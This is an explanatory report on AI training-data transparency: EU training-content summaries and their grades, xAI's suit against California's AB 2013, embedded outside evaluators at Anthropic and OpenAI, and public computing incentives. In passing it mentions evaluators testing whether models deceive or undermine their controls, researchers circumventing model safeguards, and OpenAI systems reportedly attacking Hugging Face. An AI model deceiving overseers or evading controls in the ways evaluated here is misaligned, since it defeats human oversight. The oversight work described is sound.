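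The public description summarizes the training content. Developers of open-source models must publish one too, although their duties are otherwise lighter. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form companies must fill in. Some kinds of data require a more detailed list of sources than others.

| Kind of data | What the company must publish |
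|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, and a general description of the others |
| Web pages the company scraped | The names of its crawlers, the period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether this is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
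| Data from users | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, if they are on the market |

A crawler is a program that collects web pages. A domain name is the main part of a web address, such as example.com. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

These thresholds leave out a lot. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the company used. A company that trains a model on ten trillion tokens of text from public datasets therefore has to name only the datasets with more than 300 billion tokens. Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books mentioned earlier, has about 20 billion tokens if each book averages 100,000, so the company could train on all of it without naming it.

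A company that scrapes two million web domains must list only the 200,000 that supplied the most content. A large newspaper would be on the list, but a poet's personal site probably wouldn't. If a rights holder asks about a site that isn't on the list, the Commission recommends that the company say whether it scraped the site, but doesn't require this.

Companies must also give the overall size of their data, but only by ticking one of three boxes. For text, the middle box runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so one model could have 10,000 times as much training text as another in the same box. The research and advocacy group Open Future objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that these ranges leave out the precise size and make-up of the datasets.

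The Commission says it was balancing openness against trade secrets. It asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders signed the licences and already know about it. That is reasonable for copyright purposes, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the model learned from. The Commission also decided that naming individual works would go beyond a summary.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and a company must publish the summary by the time it puts the model on the EU market. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Companies had asked for more time, but EU legislators kept the 2026 date when they agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and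 AI Act Article 53*.

The EU's penalties are much higher than California's. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

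The Commission can ask for access to a model and its source code when it evaluates the model, but this doesn't make either public.

### What companies published in Europe

Most companies waited until the Commission could fine them. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, along with a Microsoft file that looked like one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

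OpenAI put its GPT-5.2 model on the EU market on 11 December 2025. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the deadline and three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers behind the January search work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. The lab's later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80. The threat of fines is the most likely reason for the increase.

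The Lab grades each summary with a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. Evaluators answer up to 242 questions about the summary, such as whether it includes the company's contact details, and the more important questions count for more. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it. The table shows some of the results.

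| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face (SmolLM3) | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C or C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Of the 64 summaries graded so far, ten received at least a B+ for both qualities, and none of those came from a leading AI company. Apertus, the Swiss model described earlier, is fully open, so filling in the form properly did not reveal anything its developers wanted to keep secret.

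The grades depend partly on the researchers' judgement. In the published study, one person scored each document and another checked the scores, so nobody knows how closely two independent evaluators would agree. The grades also show how well a company filled in the form, which can differ from how much the public learns. Bria AI, which trains image models only on licensed pictures, received an A for usefulness in that study although the form requires very little about licensed data. The evaluators also can't check most of the answers against the data itself.

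The Lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. Google made 14 of them, and IBM made four, even though IBM had by far the highest score in the 2025 transparency index. The list is preliminary because one summary can sometimes cover several versions of a model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and whether it needs both depends on how different the two models are.

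### How much an outsider can learn

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills in every part of the form but discloses little. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The form requires a list of domain names, but OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". When asked whether it has licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI adds a box marked "Other" instead of ticking yes or no, and writes that it has "broad partnerships" with third parties.

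OpenAI's dates are also hard to interpret. For the latest date of data collection, it writes that it gathered "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, but it doesn't say when it gathered the rest. It also reports that its web crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. OpenAI may be counting pages that others collected, but it doesn't explain this, and its California posting says it started collecting data in about 2018.

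Other companies left similar gaps. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no company had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Mistral hadn't named its crawler, so website owners couldn't tell which program to block. The form also covers how companies remove illegal material such as images of child abuse, but xAI's answer for its Grok model didn't mention such images. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Microsoft, in its file for the Phi-4 model, answered the question of whether it had used public data for training with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

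Some of the information is still usable. A website owner can learn the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and block it. ChatGPT users can learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations unless they opt out. Researchers can see that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on the output of three earlier models and used more than a million hours of video, more than it reported for GPT-5.2. Customers worried about copyright claims can learn that Bria used only licensed pictures.

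The summaries are least useful to the people whose work is in the data. Shen and colleagues argue that an author needs a way to search a company's dataset to find out whether it trained on her book, and no current law gives her one. If companies listed the domains they collected data from and said which version of Common Crawl they used, she could at least look for the sites that carry her work. The Commission already requires companies to list domains, so it could demand these lists without a new law.

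Scientists learn even less from these disclosures. Neither law requires companies to report how much their training data overlaps with the questions in popular tests, so readers still can't tell whether a model scored well because it had memorized the answers. The summaries also omit the exact mix of data and the training code, so nobody could reproduce a model from them.

Descriptions are also hard to verify. Shen and colleagues compare these laws with American food labels. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled gave the wrong amount of vitamin A or C, and it later stopped testing random samples. Inspectors can measure the vitamins in food, but outsiders usually can't work out from a finished model what data went into it. The AI Office has said that it won't check whether a company used particular works.

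### Laws about safety practices

Two other American laws often grouped with AB 2013 concern safety practices more than code or data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, to release a report with each new model and to tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

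A company can obey both laws without disclosing a single data source. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. Outsiders may still learn things under these laws that they wouldn't under AB 2013, such as which dangerous abilities a company tested for. But neither law requires a company to release training code, datasets or weights.

### xAI v. Bonta

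xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day, it posted a short description of its data that it said gave away no trade secrets. It argued that the law required more than this, and in January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law until the case was over.

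To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant it on 4 March 2026, and PPC Land (2026) describes his reasoning. He first rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue. The threat of enforcement was real because the company had complied only partly and the state wouldn't promise not to enforce the law against it. He then considered xAI's three objections.

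**Taking property.** The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court accepted in the Monsanto case described earlier that trade secrets can be property. But a company must identify a trade secret specifically enough to protect it in court, and xAI argued mostly in hypotheticals. It acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not claim that its own were unique or that it cleaned its data in an unusual way. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't identified one.

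**Free speech.** xAI argued that the First Amendment protected it from having to describe its data. The outcome depended largely on how strictly the court should examine the law. Courts are strictest with laws that make people speak on a particular subject, and few such laws survive. They are more lenient when the speech is commercial, such as information that helps customers decide what to buy. Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech because it helps people choose between AI models. California therefore had to show that the law directly served an important public interest and didn't go further than necessary.

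xAI replied that no consumer could judge a model from facts about its training data, which Bernal said strained credulity. It also argued that the state was really trying to expose biased datasets, a politically contested purpose. He found that this wording came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and not from the law or any legislator. He was less sure whether the law went further than necessary, because neither side had yet supplied enough evidence. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but that this fell short of the likelihood it needed.

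xAI argued that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics isn't complete. Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that a list of examples can give fair warning of what a law requires even if it leaves some things out. He left open how the law applies to systems that a company licenses from others, because xAI hadn't said that it used any.

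xAI could still win on trade secrets if it gave the court specific facts about its data, and courts can keep such details confidential. Its case is stronger for older models than for new ones. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, and Sokhansanj notes that companies may have had good reason to expect secrecy before the law existed. But he also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their descriptions without apparent difficulty. If California accepts answers as general as theirs, xAI can hardly claim that the law would expose its secrets. If California demands more detail, the public would learn more, and xAI's claim would become stronger.

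xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in March 2026, and filed its main argument in May. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), an account by a group that supports the law, California's reply was due in July and a decision was expected later in the year. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief on 22 July in which it argued for a still more lenient test than Bernal's. When it last updated its page on the case, the court was still receiving written arguments. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

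The reason for the appeals court's decision may matter as much as who wins. If xAI won only on trade secrets, legislators could probably keep similar laws by letting companies leave trade secrets out of their disclosures, as SB 53 does. A win on free speech would be harder to work around. Sokhansanj thinks that xAI's arguments, if courts accepted them, would also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and many long-standing rules that make companies disclose financial, environmental or health information. Simpson reports that xAI has since raised constitutional objections to a second state's AI law, suing Colorado in April 2026.

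## Can outsiders check a company's work without its being made public?

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims under controlled access, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent evaluators work inside their offices. But the company usually decides who comes in, what they see and how much of the evidence they may publish, so readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. European law stops companies from choosing the researchers, but only for very large online services. Governments test some models before release but do not have to publish what they find.

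### From application to publication

Any controlled-access arrangement has to settle who may apply, who approves them, what they may see and what they may publish. Suppose a plant scientist suspects that few of the five million photographs held by the invented crop-disease company from earlier sections come from African farms. She applies to check, and the company approves her. She works in its office on a computer with no internet connection, counts the photographs by country and leaves with a table of numbers but no photographs. The company checks the table for anything confidential before she publishes it.

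A visiting researcher can answer a question about a company's data without revealing the data to rivals. But nobody else can check her result without going through the same steps. A company that picks its own visitors can also turn away the ones it expects to be critical.

Medical research has used secure data rooms like this for years. OpenSAFELY, a British service, lets researchers study the health records of most patients in England without seeing the records themselves. Researchers write their programs using made-up data, the service runs the programs on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY also publishes the programs, so anyone can read how a team reached its result.

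AI companies have opened training data to outsiders mostly when lawsuits required it. After The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, their lawyers searched its training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI set up and controlled. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the machines. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

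### The European route for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For data that isn't public, it works like this:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, say who funds her, show that she can keep the data secure and commit to publishing her results free of charge.
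2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland, decides whether she needs the data to study a "systemic risk", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. It has 80 working days.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. Within 15 days, the platform may ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request.
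4. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the platform's objection.

The company doesn't choose the researcher. A trade secret can justify changing the form of access but not refusing it outright. The researcher must also publish her results.

Applications opened on 29 October 2025, so regulators had until about late February 2026 to decide on the first ones. The part of the article that covers publicly visible platform data has been in use for longer, and platforms have resisted it. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms of service barred researchers from automatically collecting even public posts.

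The EU's Digital Services Act was written for social media and search, not for AI developers. It may still cover ChatGPT, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature in 2025. If it does, a researcher might be able to request data on how often the chatbot gave voters wrong information. She probably couldn't get the training code this way, because requests must concern risks to society, not whether a published result is correct.

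### Testing a model from outside

Outsiders can measure how often a closed model gives wrong answers by paying for access and sending it questions. This access isn't enough to study how the model reaches an answer, or how it behaves without the company's filters. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also said that people who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

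Outsiders don't need a company's permission to evaluate a model whose weights are public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists 15 of its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It did 12 in partnership with the developers. The other three, which it did without company involvement, all covered models from DeepSeek or Alibaba whose weights anyone can download.

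Researchers who test closed models without an agreement with the company run a legal risk. Companies' terms often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers have to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and not to close their accounts. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support. Because a careful researcher and a criminal may type the same things, the proposal suggested that universities or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance.

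A company's promise to allow outside research matters more than a change in copyright law. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change.

In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of researchers who don't take money from large technology companies, 72% of the independent AI researchers named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) gives this figure but not the number of people who answered. If 25 people answered, 18 of them named this barrier, and the true share among similar researchers could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. The respondents also belonged to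 a group that campaigns for better access, so they may be more dissatisfied than other researchers. The survey is fair evidence only that the complaint is common among critics of the industry. The coalition also reports that large AI companies have sent aggressive subpoenas to small non-profits.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic, and then the head of OpenAI, promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

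Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk-assessment teams do. According to EconoTimes, METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is only partly right, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can't order anything. METR's influence depends on what it can publish, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken an examiner, whose reports are mostly confidential.

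OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports and ask for a delay in publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour in its models. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic and with Article 40.

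| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Article 40 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the outsiders | Anthropic | OpenAI, person by person | A national regulator |
| What they may see | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk teams do | A handful of models, selected tests, records of past runs | The data in the approved request |
| What they may publish | Findings, minus material in set categories | Findings about released models, minus non-public information | Results, which they must publish |
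| Who decides on disputed material | Anthropic | OpenAI, with appeal to its executives and a board committee | The regulator |

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If it finds worrying behaviour in one, it can tell the committee but not the public.

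Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like", and critics said the same of the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it fell short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

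The first dispute came within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them in training, in tests and in the company's own use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI now took the scope to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

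Outsiders can't tell who is right about the scope. They know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A company can grant that right without revealing trade secrets. If it doesn't, people could mistake a narrow assessment for a broad one.

### Who controls the report, and who pays for it

Both companies had tried to keep more control than these terms give them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 13 October based on two people who knew about the negotiations. The two people said that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had recently promised to leave that to the evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to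 rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two companies at once.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew decided their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. By Anthropic's account, its trust in an evaluator affects how freely the evaluator can write, which gives a new firm a reason not to offend the company.

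Money could have a similar effect. Accenture, a large consulting company, will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, and Anthropic pays it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), the company would prefer pooled or government funding. METR and Transluce accept no payment for this work, though companies give them free use of models or computing. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that displeases a company can still lose its access.

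### What a redacted report tells readers

This kind of access allowed METR to study how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with researchers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from this material and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

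METR read an unpublished version of Anthropic's report and learned things that the company's public statements did not reveal. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, it was less certain and said the overall speed-up could plausibly be greater than that. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but gave a different impression from that figure, and only someone who had read both versions could point this out.

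METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough. The main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the team also relied on evidence it couldn't show. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The team was free to state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

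Redaction matters more for a judgement like this one than for a simple measurement. If METR had reported that 4% of a test's questions were in the training data, readers would have lost little by not seeing the data. Here, experts could arrive at 1.1 or 2.9 depending on how they weigh the evidence, so readers need to see it to decide whether they agree. METR noted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

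Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked the company for the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, because the missing details could help other developers go faster (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She agreed that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026, under the same title) replied the same day. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, since sharing the report privately with the committee would not help competitors. Anthropic has a good argument against publishing the details, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from the committee, unless the company doubts that the committee would keep them confidential.

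### When the outsider is a government

Governments can sometimes check work that the public can't see. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most capable models before their developers release them, according to a written answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The companies take part voluntarily. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, presumably this one. In the December answer, the government described its relationship with Anthropic as strong.

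The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two institutes' published findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned in the first section, show that government testing can inform the public, though the institutes were not required to publish them.

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Although the order says it creates no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls the same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, the law and national security publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions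 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model found flaws in software could help attackers, but that doesn't justify keeping the framework's rules secret. A government could list the models it tested, the dates and whether the developer changed anything as a result, without describing any weakness. Without such a list, the public can't tell from a model's release whether officials examined the model or what they thought of it.

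Government access can protect people who never learn of it, if officials find a danger and the developer fixes it. It helps science much less, because researchers cannot cite or repeat a secret test.

### Total research transparency

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR discusses the opposite extreme, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the agreement, everyone could see roughly anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment that any researcher can run. Weights and customers' data would stay protected, and even the companies' own researchers could not see the weights directly.

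A company could give outsiders confidential access to its training code and data. This would serve reproducibility far better than an open-weight release, which makes a model's weights public but usually not the code and data used to train it. Most outsiders still couldn't pay for the computing that the largest experiments need.

Cotra bases her main argument on her experience of doing it the other way. For a report on risks at four companies, METR had to send written questions, each with an obvious link to a particular danger. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, for example, but not for a detailed description of a company's training process, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss them, and when others were allowed to, they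 raised many points that the first group had missed.

She also thinks that open research would make rules much easier to enforce, because researchers at rival companies have the expertise to spot a violation and a strong reason to report it. Open research would also make it harder for a company to build a model that secretly serves the company's interests, which matters if governments and armies come to depend on AI models.

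Cotra herself says the drawbacks are very large. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research that every rival could copy the same day, which is the problem Arrow described. An international agreement might accept this weaker incentive deliberately to slow the race, but a country acting alone would mostly be helping its competitors. Cotra expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, and her job is to develop one.

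### What controlled access can replace

Controlled access works best for questions that can be stated in advance and answered with a number or a yes or no. An inspector can search a dataset for the questions in a popular test, or recompute a score from a model's answers, and report the result without revealing much else. For these purposes, controlled access is a good substitute for publication, and a better one than companies' summaries of their own training data. It can also cover data that companies won't publish, such as users' conversations, which an approved researcher might study safely.

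Private review is a poor substitute for publication when the answer depends on judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only a verdict. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could disagree with the evaluators, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a lenient one. Her last point matters most while companies choose their evaluators, because a company that hires a lenient one loses nothing if nobody can see the work.

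These arrangements don't let outsiders build on what they see. A METR employee who learns a better training method at Anthropic can't use it elsewhere or teach it to students. The published scopes also concern safety, so they don't include rerunning an experiment to check its result. Chance discoveries, like the discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B, will be rare.

Companies could improve outside checks without publishing more of their work. A regulator or another neutral body could choose the evaluators and rule on disputed redactions, as regulators do under Article 40. Every evaluator could list what it asked for and what the company refused, as Transluce plans to do.

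Evaluators could also publish more of their own methods, as OpenSAFELY does with its programs. When METR investigated how OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face, it described its methodology but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra says such reports can't show everything because time is limited and redactions have to be cleared. Company researchers give much the same reasons for publishing papers without code.

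## Which public incentives could make companies share more?

Governments can offer companies computing power, money, lighter legal duties or public data in return for openness. So far, these offers have mostly supported universities and non-profits, or rewarded companies for releasing what they would have released anyway. A well-designed offer could persuade a small company whose advantage lies in its data to publish its training code, but no realistic sum would persuade a leading developer to publish the code behind its flagship model.

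### Free computing power

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in 2024. It gives researchers free use of supercomputers, cloud services and models, some of them contributed by companies. The NSF reports that the pilot has supported over 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners. In September 2026, the NSF set up a centre in San Diego to run NAIRR as a lasting programme. The centre will receive $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), who wrote for the supercomputer centre that leads it.

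Columbia University's guide for applicants, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, explains that all results must be open and publishable, and that teams should make everything they produce public "to the extent possible". That phrase leaves room to hold back code. In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot also told applicants who expected commercially valuable results to make their own arrangements with the computing provider.

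The openness rule covers mostly academics and few companies. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, start-ups and small businesses can apply only if they hold federal grants. Larger companies take part mainly as donors. The NSF's announcement doesn't include the number of projects that released code.

The European Union does the opposite, giving companies easy access to supercomputers but requiring almost no openness. It has chosen 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres with staff who help companies and researchers use them. Companies whose applications succeed get the computing time free. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the centres with member states, says users generally commit to acknowledging the resources in related publications, contributing to events and submitting a report. It doesn't list releasing code among these commitments.

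A release condition might put some of these companies off. For *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups*, Króliński and Lemke (2026) interviewed ten organisations in Poland, five of them AI start-ups, before either of the country's two factories had opened. All five start-ups named the cost of computing as an important constraint, but six of the ten organisations raised concerns about protecting their intellectual property. One start-up attributed up to 95% of its value to data it had collected and labelled, and had bought its own machines partly to keep that data safe.

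Ten interviews in one country can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that a company may value its data and its code very differently. A start-up like that one would refuse to publish its dataset in return for computing, but it might agree to publish its training code.

### A grant for fully open models

The clearest example of public money leading to open releases is a grant to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that makes the fully open Olmo models. In 2025, the NSF committed $75 million and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million to a project to build open models for American scientists. By May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project had a new computing cluster and had supported several releases, including nine new datasets and Molmo 2, a model that analyses video. In October, Ai2 released a new version of its training software for large models.

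Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of the computing in a training effort goes to exploratory work rather than the final model. A funder that asks only for the finished weights therefore receives only a small part of the work it paid for. Failed experiments are especially useful to share because other teams can avoid repeating them.

The grant worked because Ai2 already wanted to be open. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to help pay, since researchers who build on open models need chips to run them. Neither is a reason to expect that the same money would make a company like OpenAI publish its training code.

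The $152 million is also a modest sum. Spread over five years, it comes to about $30 million a year, or three times what IBM spent on its small Granite model. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in early 2026 to work on much larger models. The chair of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". A researcher who left Ai2 wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo had been influential despite performing far below the frontier. So at this price, governments can fund good open models for science, but not open versions of the strongest models.

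### Conditions on government purchases

Governments also buy a great deal of software, and as buyers they can ask for things that regulators can't. In 2016, the US government told its agencies to release at least 20% of their new custom-written code as open source during a three-year trial. A law passed in 2024 requires agencies to share such code with each other. Both measures cover code that contractors write for the government, but they don't give an agency that subscribes to a chatbot any claim to the chatbot's code.

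US federal rules on buying language models have required little disclosure. An executive order of July 2025 required the models that agencies buy to be politically neutral, and let companies show this by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. It told officials to avoid requiring companies to disclose weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

Agencies could ask AI companies to disclose more without asking for trade secrets. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to the US government for $1, which suggests they wanted its business. Agencies compare models partly by test scores, so they have good reason to ask how many of the test questions were in the training data. As an earlier section explained, a company could publish that figure without revealing anything else. A purchasing rule that asked for it would increase disclosure but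 not the sharing of code or data, though it would reach companies that grants don't.

### Lighter legal duties for open-source models

The EU's AI Act exempts companies from some paperwork if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to write the detailed technical documentation for the AI Office or the information for companies that build on the model. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Legislators kept the summary requirement because releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data.

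To qualify for the exemption, a company must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. It doesn't have to release the training code or data. A company that publishes only the weights and basic documentation gets the same exemption as one that publishes everything, which gives companies no reason to release more.

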